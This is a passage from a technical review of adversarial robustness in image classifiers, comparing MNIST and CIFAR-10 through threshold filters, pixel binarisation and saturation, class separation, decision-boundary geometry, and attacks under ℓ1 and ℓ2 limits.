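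The objection is correct in the Gaussian model. If the learner with one training example fits a cloud around that example and draws a million new points from it, the average of those points is almost exactly the original example, noise included, so the robust error stays at 98%.

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy, above the previous record. If the generator learned only from the 50,000 original training images, then training it, drawing images from it and training a classifier on them form a single learning algorithm whose only input is the original dataset. Any lower bound on the data that all algorithms need would apply to this one too. The original images must therefore have contained enough information for about 72% robust accuracy, which adversarial training on them directly failed to extract.

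The source of the improvement is less clear. One possible explanation is that a good generator embodies assumptions about how images vary, since Schmidt and colleagues named prior knowledge as one of two ways around the Gaussian bound. Another is that the generator supplies many more points at which the classifier can learn to keep its prediction stable. Altering the existing images is a poor substitute. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular methods. Blanking out patches raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, still below what early stopping achieves, and an automatically chosen mix of distortions had no effect.

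The photographs from the web collection added new information, and the gains from them are what we would expect if CIFAR-10 had too little data. The gains from generated images count against the stronger claim that CIFAR-10 is too small for any algorithm to do much better than 50% robust accuracy. It is unknown whether its 50,000 images contain enough information for 80%, since no experiment has reached that figure and no theorem about real photographs rules it out.

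## Threshold filters in networks trained on MNIST

If the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues describes MNIST reasonably well, a robust classifier should start by rounding each pixel towards black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST networks had learned to do something close to this, although adversarial training does not specify such a step.

### Three working filters out of 32

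The network is small enough to inspect almost weight by weight. Its first layer is convolutional and has 32 filters. At every position in the image a filter adds up the weighted pixels beneath it, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a ReLU, the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A typical filter combines neighbouring pixels and so responds to something like an edge.

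Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones, which differed only in their random starts and served as the public and secret networks of the *MNIST challenge*. Both robust networks used just 3 of the 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight cannot combine pixels. It multiplies one pixel value x by a constant α and subtracts another constant β:

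$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta).$$

The output stays at zero until the pixel value reaches β/α, then increases linearly. The rest of the network therefore receives three copies of the image, each with the darker pixels set to zero.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for the secret network:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\,(x - 0.3)), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34\,(x - 0.3)), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86\,(x - 0.7)).$$

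They describe the other 29 filters as having very small weights, whereas Mądry and colleagues treat them as unused. h₁ and h₂ switch on at the same point, so h₂ is h₁ multiplied by about 2.2, and the layer has only two cut-offs, at 0.3 and 0.7.

These values are ε and 1 − ε for the ε = 0.3 used in training, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, since an adversary can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at most 0.7. Tramèr and Boneh trained another MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks, and its first layer also learned threshold filters, with a cut-off at ε.

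### A black, a grey and a white pixel

The table shows the filters' outputs for three pixels, before and after the largest change the adversary may make. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the black pixel can only get lighter and the white one only darker. The last column shows a combination of two thresholds, explained below.

| Pixel | Value | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7) |
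|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Grey, lowered by 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey, raised by 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| White | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
| White, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.4 |

The attack has no effect on the black pixel, because all three filters output zero before and after it. Mądry and colleagues write that a threshold filter is immune to changes in pixels below β − ε, but this leaves out the weight α. The correct limit is β/α − ε, which is exactly 0 for the filters that switch on at 0.3, so they fully protect only pure black pixels. These make up most of the background in MNIST images.

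The white pixel is less well preserved, losing 43% of its signal in h₁ and h₂ and all of it in h₃, although the first two filters still separate it clearly from black. In the Bernoulli model, by contrast, thresholding restores both colours exactly.

A network can get the exact version by subtracting one thresholded output from the other, as in the last column. The difference is 0 for every pixel value up to 0.3, and it is 0.4 for every value from 0.7 upwards, so the attack has no effect on black or white pixels. The second layer has the inputs it needs to compute this difference, but Mądry and colleagues do not report whether it does. They report only that its weights are fairly sparse, spread over a wider range than in the ordinary network, and matter only where they apply to the outputs of the three working filters.

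The mechanism fails on the grey pixel because the adversary can make it look either black or white. In the last column, a change of 0.3 is enough to reach either end of the scale.

If the network relies on threshold filters, its robust accuracy should fall abruptly once ε exceeds 0.3, because the adversary can then switch on the hundreds of black background pixels. Mądry and colleagues tested the network at larger radii and found a sharp drop shortly after 0.3.

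### Building the thresholds in

Finding threshold filters in a robust network does not prove that they make it robust. Mądry and colleagues tested this by building the features they had observed into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

On its own, this result would be strong evidence against the threshold explanation. But others have had much more success with a cruder method, rounding the pixel values of the image itself.

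Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, counted pixels to explain why rounding should work. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With ε = 0.3, an adversary can push only those 6% across a cut-off of 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues then binarised the inputs of a network trained without adversarial examples. An iterative attack with full access to the network produced an error rate of at most 11.4%. Accuracy was therefore at least 88.6%, almost the same as the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training.

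Rounding causes gradient masking, which probably made the match look closer than it was. When Chen and colleagues used an attack that gets around this masking, a binarised ordinary network scored only 75.4%, or 80.9% if they had first trained it further on binarised images. The comparison is loose because the networks were not the same, but binarisation, a single fixed operation, still recovers most of the robustness that adversarial training achieves on MNIST.

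Mądry and colleagues do not describe the features they built by hand, so any explanation of why those features failed is a guess. The table shows one likely reason. True rounding removes the adversary's change from every white pixel, but the ReLU filters let a good part of it through all along the pen stroke. Later layers have to tolerate what remains, and they learn to do so during adversarial training.

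The later layers of the robust networks looked different, in both the second-layer weights and the output-layer biases. These biases, which raise or lower the network's score for each digit, varied widely across digits and followed much the same pattern in both robust networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that attacks can more easily cause images to be misclassified as some digits, and that the network learns to require stronger evidence before predicting those digits.

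Schmidt and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment. They replaced the first convolutional layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer of two channels,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x - (1 - \varepsilon)),$$

which is the same pair of cut-offs that the robust networks had learned. They trained the remaining layers on subsets of the data, in some runs with ordinary training and in others against PGD. For adversarial training, ε in the filters was the training radius. Ordinary training has no radius, so there they used 0.1, which puts the cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9.

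With either kind of training, the networks with the fixed layer needed far fewer images to reach good robust accuracy than the same networks without it. Against an adversary with ε = 0.1, adding the layer without otherwise changing the network or its training brought results close to the best of the time.

The extra layer restricts the network rather than making it more powerful, since the original first layer could have learned the same two filters and still had plenty of others. But with these filters fixed, the network does not have to learn from a limited number of images that the exact shade of a pixel is unreliable. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that this kind of prior knowledge could make up for a shortage of training examples. They also conjecture that thresholding explains many of the successful defences on MNIST, including ones whose designers did not intend it.

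In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding threshold filters made no significant difference. This is expected if the cut-offs were set by the same rule as on MNIST. With ε = 8/255, the cut-offs are about 0.03 and 0.97, and most pixel values in a photograph lie between them. For those pixels, the first channel subtracts 0.03 and passes on the adversary's change at full strength, while the second outputs zero.

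### Changing the pixels and keeping the pictures

These experiments alter the network or how it processes its input. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the datasets instead. If MNIST is easy because its pixels are nearly binary, adding grey to MNIST should lower robust accuracy, and removing intermediate shades from CIFAR-10 should raise it. They trained new networks on each altered dataset and tested them on images altered in the same way.

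A reversible alteration to the images need not change standard accuracy. A classifier can undo the alteration and then answer as before, so the lowest possible standard error stays the same. The lowest possible robust error can change, because the alteration also changes the distances between images.

Ding and colleagues give an example with points spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Suppose first that the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. An adversary can then flip only the points within ε of that boundary, a fraction 2ε. Now rearrange the points, reversibly, so that the label depends on whether the sum of all coordinates exceeds d/2. The best standard error is still zero, but the robust error of the classifier that achieves it is at least

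$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the first arrangement has a robust error of 20% and the second at least 96.8%.

Researchers made MNIST greyer by replacing each pixel with the larger of its original value and the average over a small square around it. This surrounds each pen stroke with a grey halo. They also made a binarised version, with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Ordinary training gave nearly the same standard accuracy on all the versions. Under adversarial training with ε = 0.3, robust accuracy fell markedly as the halo widened, and on the binarised digits it was almost equal to standard accuracy.

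For CIFAR-10 they used an operation called saturation, which pushes every pixel value x away from mid-grey:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x - 1)\,|2x - 1|^{2/p}.$$

At level p = 2 the image is unchanged. As p grows, every colour value approaches 0 or 1. For example, 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. The pictures look garish at level 16 but are still recognisable, and an ordinary network classifies them almost as well as the originals.

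With adversarial training at the usual ε = 8/255, by contrast, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% at level 16, while the same network's accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Lowering the level to 1 moved the pixels towards mid-grey and reduced robust accuracy to 33.0%.

The 79.7% is higher than the April 2026 record on unmodified CIFAR-10, but it was measured with a 10-step PGD attack, which is much weaker than the attacks used for that record. Ding and colleagues reached this accuracy with the 2017 training method and no additional images. This is the best evidence that pixel values, and not just the subject matter of the pictures, account for much of the gap between the two datasets.

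In the original image, an adversary has to move a value of 0.6 by about three times ε to push it past mid-grey. At level 16 that value becomes 0.91, and the adversary would have to move it by thirteen times ε. It is therefore very hard to change whether a value is light or dark, and the distinction between light and dark preserves enough of the picture for a network to recognise what it shows. Beyond level 64, networks are less able to recognise the picture from that distinction, and even ordinary training loses accuracy.

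PGD can overestimate robustness, so a proof is useful. Ding and colleagues trained a network on binarised MNIST with a method that also certifies robustness, and proved that at most 3.00% of test images are misclassified or have an adversarial example. The network misclassified 2.35% of test images without an attack, so an adversary could add at most 0.65 percentage points. On the original MNIST, the same method could only guarantee a robust error of at most 37.7%. Some of that difference may reflect how tight the proofs are, because the method can fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example.

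The tests also covered Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images contain many intermediate greys, and a version of it that an edge detector had reduced to black and white outlines.

| Accuracy | Fashion-MNIST | Edges only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Standard accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

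The outlines contain less information and are harder to classify, yet robust accuracy on them is 21 points higher. A dataset can evidently be harder than MNIST and still have the same weakness as a test of robustness.

### Other explanations for the effect

Saturation changes more than the number of grey pixels, so Ding and colleagues tested whether one of its other effects explained their results. One candidate was the size of the region of perturbations available to the adversary. An attack can raise or lower a mid-grey pixel but can only raise a pixel at 0. Because a CIFAR-10 image has thousands of pixel values, this region is larger by a factor of nearly 2³⁰⁰⁰ for the original images than for fully saturated ones. But when they let the attack push pixels below 0 and above 1, which makes the region equally large for all images, the results did not change in the way this explanation predicts.

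The distance between classes was a better candidate for explaining robust accuracy. Pushing pixel values towards the ends of the scale moves images apart, and robust accuracy tended to rise with the distance between classes across the altered datasets. To separate the effect of distance from that of pixel values, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of original and binarised MNIST until the classes were as far apart as in a smoothed version.

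| Smoothing square | Distance between classes | Robust accuracy: smoothed | Robust accuracy: original, less contrast | Robust accuracy: binarised, less contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At equal distances, networks fail on six or seven times as many smoothed images as binarised ones. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that no simple measure captures what makes a dataset robust. The threshold explanation also predicts this difference. In the last row, reducing the contrast moves black from 0 to about 0.1 and white from 1 to about 0.9. An adversary with ε = 0.3 can bring them to 0.4 and 0.6, but a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them. Smoothing, however, creates grey pixels that the adversary can push across any cut-off.

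This control used MNIST. On CIFAR-10, saturation both removes intermediate shades and increases the distance between classes, so it is unclear how much each effect contributes to the rise from 43.2% to 79.7%.

The threshold explanation fits another result less well. Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction to CIFAR-10, raising each pixel value to a power γ to make the whole picture lighter or darker. For γ between 0.6 and 1.4, standard accuracy under ordinary training hardly changed, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. Gamma correction does not sort pixels into black and white, so something else about the distribution of pixel values must matter too. Ding and colleagues had no definitive explanation in 2019.

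Pixel values also do not determine how much training data a network needs. When Ding and colleagues trained on subsets, robust test accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 images on the MNIST variants but was still rising with the full training set on the CIFAR-10 variants. The difference held even between binarised MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10, which both consist entirely of zeros and ones, as the Bernoulli model requires. That model has a single template for each class, and no single template covers all the frogs in CIFAR-10, even when the images are fully saturated.

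## Measured distance and curvature of decision boundaries on the two datasets

Mądry and colleagues expected robust boundaries to be more complicated than ordinary ones because they have to separate whole boxes of allowed changes, not just points. The toy models predict more specifically that the best robust boundary is a plane in the Gaussian model and a staircase of flat pieces in the Bernoulli model. Several groups have since measured the boundaries of real networks, and their results agree with parts of both accounts.

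### Network size

If robust boundaries are more complicated, a network should need more capacity to represent them. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network with two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 hidden units. They then kept doubling its size. The very small networks that failed under adversarial training came from this series. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide.

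| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The extra width helped mostly on unmodified images, adding 7.9 points of standard accuracy to the adversarially trained network but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. We would expect this if a small network can bend its boundary around the boxes only by misplacing it elsewhere. The evidence is indirect, since a small network might also fail because the training problem is harder to optimise.

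### Room between the classes

A decision boundary can separate the boxes of radius ε around images of different classes only if those boxes don't overlap, so the images must be more than 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found the closest pairs of images from different classes in each dataset by exhaustive search.

| ℓ∞ distance, pixels 0 to 1 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
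|---|---|---|
| Needed at the usual ε (2ε) | 0.6 | 0.063 |
| Closest training images of different classes | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Closest test and training images of different classes | 0.812 | 0.220 |
| Closest training images with different labels, after random relabelling | 0.231 | 0.125 |

In both datasets, images from different classes are far enough apart that the boxes of allowed perturbations around them don't overlap. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 3.4 times as far apart as necessary, compared with 1.2 times in MNIST at the usual ε = 0.3. (Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on MNIST, which leaves more space.) Overlapping boxes therefore can't explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on CIFAR-10.

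Yang and colleagues proved that separation of this kind guarantees a perfectly robust classifier. Let Xᵢ be the set of all images of class i that can ever occur, and label each input with the class whose set is closest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}(x, X_i).$$

Suppose the CIFAR-10 classes are 0.212 apart and an adversary changes a picture of a frog by 0.031. The changed picture is at most 0.031 from the set of frogs and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class, so its nearest class is still "frog".

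However, a learner has only 50,000 examples from the sets Xᵢ, and a new frog image may be far from every frog in the training set. The random relabelling in the last row of the table shows that separation is weak evidence that labels can be learned. Yang and colleagues included it to show that images of different classes are further apart than images in general. But even with random labels, the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.125 apart, twice the distance needed. By the same theorem, a perfectly robust classifier exists for the random labels too, even though no one could learn to predict them on new images.

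CIFAR-10 images are far apart mainly because ℓ∞ distance depends on the single value that differs most, and among 3,072 values at least one nearly always differs a lot. The nearest training image of another class is 0.479 away on average. When labels are assigned at random, the nearest image with a different label is 0.476 away on average. The labels matter more on MNIST, where these averages are 0.990 and 0.902.

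Theoretical results confirm that separation does not remove the need for data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers a family of well-separated distributions. The number of examples needed on these distributions does not depend on the dimension d for standard linear classification, but grows in proportion to d for robust linear classification. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always find a perfectly accurate one, but the robust classifier need not be learnable from the data.

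To check that a neural network can represent a suitable boundary, Yang and colleagues also trained one with the test images included in the training data. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 99.99% robust accuracy on those images at ε = 0.031. This result does not measure generalisation, but it shows that a standard architecture has enough capacity for its boundary to avoid the boxes around both the training and test images. In networks trained without the test images, dropout (switching off random units during training) helped somewhat, raising the robust test accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowing its robust generalisation gap from 43 points to 26.

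A finite dataset can be separated even if the classes it was sampled from are not. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a strong attack within 8/255 can make about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images unrecognisable, which suggests that some real classes are closer together than these distances imply.

### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Even if a robust boundary exists, trained networks may not learn it. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance to the boundary separately for coarse and fine changes to an image. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. For each frequency band, they looked for the shortest ℓ2 change within the band that altered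 the network's answer, and called its length the margin.

On MNIST, an ordinary network had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Small changes to the overall shape of a digit could fool it, but small changes to fine texture had little effect. On CIFAR-10 the margins were nearly even across the spectrum, so an adversary could fool the network with either coarse or fine changes.

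These patterns come largely from the data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every MNIST image and trained a new network, the large and small margins swapped as well. They then removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10, keeping the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequency components. A network trained on the blurred images had large margins at high frequencies and still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network. Although the fine detail added little accuracy, the ordinary network had come to depend on it and got only 27.5% of the blurred images right.

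MNIST contains usable fine detail too. A network trained on digits with their low frequencies removed correctly classified 98.7% of similarly filtered test images. Ordinary MNIST networks make little use of this detail, which gives an adversary fewer ways to attack them.

Adversarial training increased the margins on both datasets, most at high frequencies. The larger increase at high frequencies is surprising on CIFAR-10, because the perturbations used in training were mostly low-frequency. A small experiment with artificial data suggests how a slight shift in the training points can change the boundary in an unrelated direction. Each point had 100 coordinates, two of which indicated the class. The first of these two was s for one class and −s for the other. Along the second, the classes alternated in bands 10 units apart.

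When s was below 0.2, the network did not use the first coordinate and learned a boundary that switched back and forth between the bands. Once s exceeded 0.5, the learned boundary abruptly became nearly flat and used only the first coordinate. Both networks classified every test point correctly, but the flat boundary was only about half a unit from the data at the changeover, while the alternating one could stay five units away. The more complicated boundary is therefore more robust in this case, but ordinary training stops producing it as soon as a simpler one is available. If an adversary can hide the first coordinate during training, the simpler boundary is no longer available.

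Boundary changes can also be very local. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and trained an existing network a little further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images but changed much less around 1,000 others. This resembles the robust generalisation gap on a small scale, although after full adversarial training the frequency margins were similar on training and test images.

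### Finding the boundary one direction at a time

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They derive the directions to examine from each image rather than choosing frequency bands in advance.

1. Start from a correctly classified test image and find the shortest ℓ2 change that makes the network misclassify it, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
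2. Find the shortest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, with each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones.

If x is the image with true label y, the m-th change is

$$\delta_m = \arg\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y,\;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^n,\;\; \delta\cdot\delta_k = 0 \text{ for } k < m.$$

The search is approximate and may miss a closer part of the boundary, so the distances are upper bounds. To see what happens between the directions, Paiton and colleagues also sampled random combinations of those directions and followed each one until the network's predicted class changed.

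The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 test images to compare an ordinary residual network with an adversarially trained one. The adversarial training radius was 0.5, which must be an ℓ2 length, because an ℓ∞ adversary with that radius could turn every image grey. The table gives accuracy after a change of a stated length in the first direction, the one in which the boundary is closest.

| ℓ2 length of the change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
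|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

Adversarial training thus moved the boundary several times further away. (The accuracies combine the 100 images, all correctly classified at the start, with each network's standard accuracy, so 65.4% stands for 72 images out of 100.)

For both networks, the search found 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary increased only slowly from one to the next. The distance also changed smoothly between these directions. An image is therefore close to the boundary across a large, continuous region, which counts against an early idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

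### Measuring how the boundary bends

The curvature of a curve at a point is the inverse of the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of ½, and a straight line has a curvature of 0. A surface can bend differently in different directions, and its principal curvatures are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions that includes those of strongest bending. A decision boundary in the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one fewer than the number of pixel values in an image.

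The boundary between classes i and j is where their scores are equal, or F = fᵢ − fⱼ = 0. Its curvature along a unit vector v that lies in the boundary is

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|},$$

where H contains the second derivatives of F. An ordinary ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so H is zero on every piece and undefined at the joins. Paiton and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with ELU, a similar function that is smooth enough to have a second derivative everywhere except at zero. The change had little effect on accuracy.

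Paiton and colleagues' published derivation has a wrong index in one mixed second derivative. The error disappears if the axes are first rotated so that one is perpendicular to the boundary. They recommend rotating the axes but do not specify this rotation. They tested their code on spheres, but this test cannot detect the error because a sphere's mixed second derivatives are zero. They do, however, report accurate results on other known functions. The broad comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than any individual curvature value.

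On CIFAR-10, adversarial training flattened the decision boundary. The flattening was clear in the full image space and among the adversarial directions, but weaker among random directions. A much larger network showed the same pattern. At every measured point, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, like a saddle.

Some of the flattening may be due to scale. If a boundary keeps its shape but becomes four times as large and four times as far away, its curvature falls to a quarter. Adversarial training also increased the distance to the boundary, and Paiton and colleagues did not separate this effect from the flattening.

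A flatter boundary is consistent with the expectation that robust boundaries are more complicated. Curvature describes a boundary at one point, and a boundary can be nearly flat at each measured point and still bend around the image as a whole. If the boundary were a single plane, the search would find only one direction, because any movement at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to the plane. Even a linear classifier with ten classes would give at most nine directions, one for each rival class, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. The 50 directions found for every CIFAR-10 image therefore suggest a boundary that is far from a simple plane. The flattening does not prove that CIFAR-10 behaves like the Gaussian model.

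### The same measurements on MNIST

Paiton and colleagues repeated the experiments on 500 MNIST test images. They trained both kinds of network from five random starts, and the results varied little. They do not state the architecture or the norm and radius of the adversarial training. Distances were much larger than on CIFAR-10. In the nearest direction, the robust MNIST network kept 69.0% accuracy at a length of 2, slightly more than the robust CIFAR-10 network kept at a length of 0.5.

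The contrast is even sharper in later directions. This table gives accuracy at a length of 2.

| Direction | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 69.0% |
| 3rd | 0.0% | 10.9% | 47.9% | 95.0% |
| 5th | 0.0% | 13.6% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| 10th | 0.0% | 17.3% | 93.6% | 98.6% |

Without knowing the MNIST training radius, we can't tell how much of the difference between the two robust networks comes from the data. This problem doesn't affect the ordinary networks, which also differ. In the third direction, the ordinary MNIST network kept 95.8% accuracy at a length of 1, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 5.7% at a length of 0.25.

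For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Much of the contrast with CIFAR-10 follows from the limits on pixel values, so the lower count does not by itself show that MNIST networks have fewer weaknesses. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, an allowed change can only raise the zeros and lower the ones, so two changes that affect the same pixel must move it the same way. That pixel then adds a positive amount to the dot product δ·δ′, and no other pixel can cancel it. Two changes can therefore be at right angles only if they have no pixels in common.

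Each new direction on such an image must therefore change different pixels, and the search soon runs out of useful ones. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so this restriction applies to most of the image and helps explain why accuracy on MNIST rises so quickly from one direction to the next. CIFAR-10's intermediate pixel values can increase or decrease, so changes can share pixels and still be at right angles.

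The same limits put much of the MNIST boundary out of reach for an adversary who has to produce a valid image. When Paiton and colleagues sampled combinations of the first six directions for the ordinary network, the boundary was outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time. The adversarial examples they did find mostly lay in a thin region between the boundary and the edge of that range. This advantage of near-binary images exists before any adversarial training.

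Overall curvature was larger on CIFAR-10, which may again be partly due to scale, since the MNIST boundaries are further from the images. Within the adversarial directions, however, the robust MNIST network had a more curved boundary than the robust CIFAR-10 network. Scale alone would make the MNIST boundary less curved, so this result is better evidence of a difference in shape.

### What a staircase would look like

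The robust MNIST networks of 2017 had threshold filters in their first layer, which should produce a decision boundary with steps. These measurements can't establish whether those steps cause the extra curvature on MNIST, as an example with five pixels shows.

Suppose each pixel is +1 or −1, and an image has four positive pixels and one negative. Both classifiers from the earlier three-pixel example, the plain sum and the majority vote after thresholding, answer +1. With no limits on pixel values, their boundaries are at these distances:

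| Distance from the image to the boundary | Sum of pixels (plane) | Majority vote (staircase) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 | 1 |

A staircase-shaped boundary and a tilted plane differ greatly in their ℓ∞ distance from an image but hardly at all in their ℓ2 distance. Paiton and colleagues measured ℓ2 distance, so the large distances they found on MNIST don't show which shape the boundary has.

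Curvature is not decisive either. To change the majority vote, the adversary has to bring two positive pixels to zero, and the nearest such point is on a fold where two flat pieces of the staircase meet. A smooth network would round off the fold, producing strong curvature there. But the boundary bends along the direction in which one of the two pixels rises as the other falls. The search's first direction lowers both pixels together, and its second uses the other two positive pixels, so neither captures the bend. In this example, a staircase would add curvature overall but none within the adversarial directions, where the robust MNIST network was the more curved one.

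The measurements are consistent with a stepped boundary on MNIST, but they do not show that the networks have one. Measuring ℓ∞ distances on networks already known to contain threshold filters would be a more direct test.

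## What robustness to small pixel changes leaves out on MNIST

Threshold filters protect the robust MNIST networks of 2017 only while no pixel changes by more than about 0.3. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, an adversary can change a few pixels completely, and these networks are then about as weak as ordinary ones. Standard attacks did not reveal this at first. Mądry and colleagues estimated that fooling their network took a median ℓ2 change of more than 5, but *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) lowered this estimate to 1.4 with a different attack.

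### Why gradient attacks stall

An ℓ2 limit of 2 lets an adversary turn four black pixels white, since that change has length √4 = 2, and an ℓ1 limit of 10 allows ten. A few white pixels in the right place can change the network's answer, but gradient masking keeps PGD from finding that place. Tramèr and Boneh traced this masking to the network's filters, whose output stays at zero until a pixel passes 0.3. A tiny change to a black pixel leaves the output at zero, so the loss is flat across most of the background and then jumps.

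An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 never reaches the jumps. PGD works well on the remaining smooth part, so the network's ℓ∞ results are real.

Some attacks, such as the Pointwise Attack and the Boundary Attack, need only the network's predictions, not its gradients. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues designed, adds random black and white specks until the network misclassifies the image, then restores as many pixels as it can while the image stays misclassified. Tramèr and Boneh ran both kinds of attack on 1,000 test images, with an ℓ1 limit of 10 on MNIST and 7.8 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ2 limit of 2.

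| Network | ℓ1, gradient attack | ℓ1, Pointwise Attack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.2% | 29.6% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ | 19.4% | 52.7% | – | – |

Gradient attacks use more information than gradient-free attacks, so they should do more damage, and they do in every row except that of the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. Under the strongest attack for each image, that network's accuracy is 12.1% within the ℓ1 limit and 11.3% within the ℓ2 limit, compared with 12.4% and 8.5% for the ordinary network. The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy is 6.8% if the adversary can also choose an ℓ∞ change.

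Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives little protection against ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 either, with 16.4% accuracy under all attacks combined. Unlike on MNIST, though, a gradient attack is enough to reveal this weakness.

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network does better under ℓ2 PGD than the network trained against ℓ2 PGD. The ℓ2-trained network would have had a lower training loss if it had also learned thresholds. The solution it learned instead has a higher loss but turned out to be far more robust.

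### A classifier that redraws the digit

Thresholding has another weakness, unrelated to gradients. If a classifier rounds pixels at 0.5, an adversary can flip a black or white pixel by changing it by only 0.5. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the adversary can flip nine pixels (0.5 × √9 = 1.5), but without rounding it could fully change only two.

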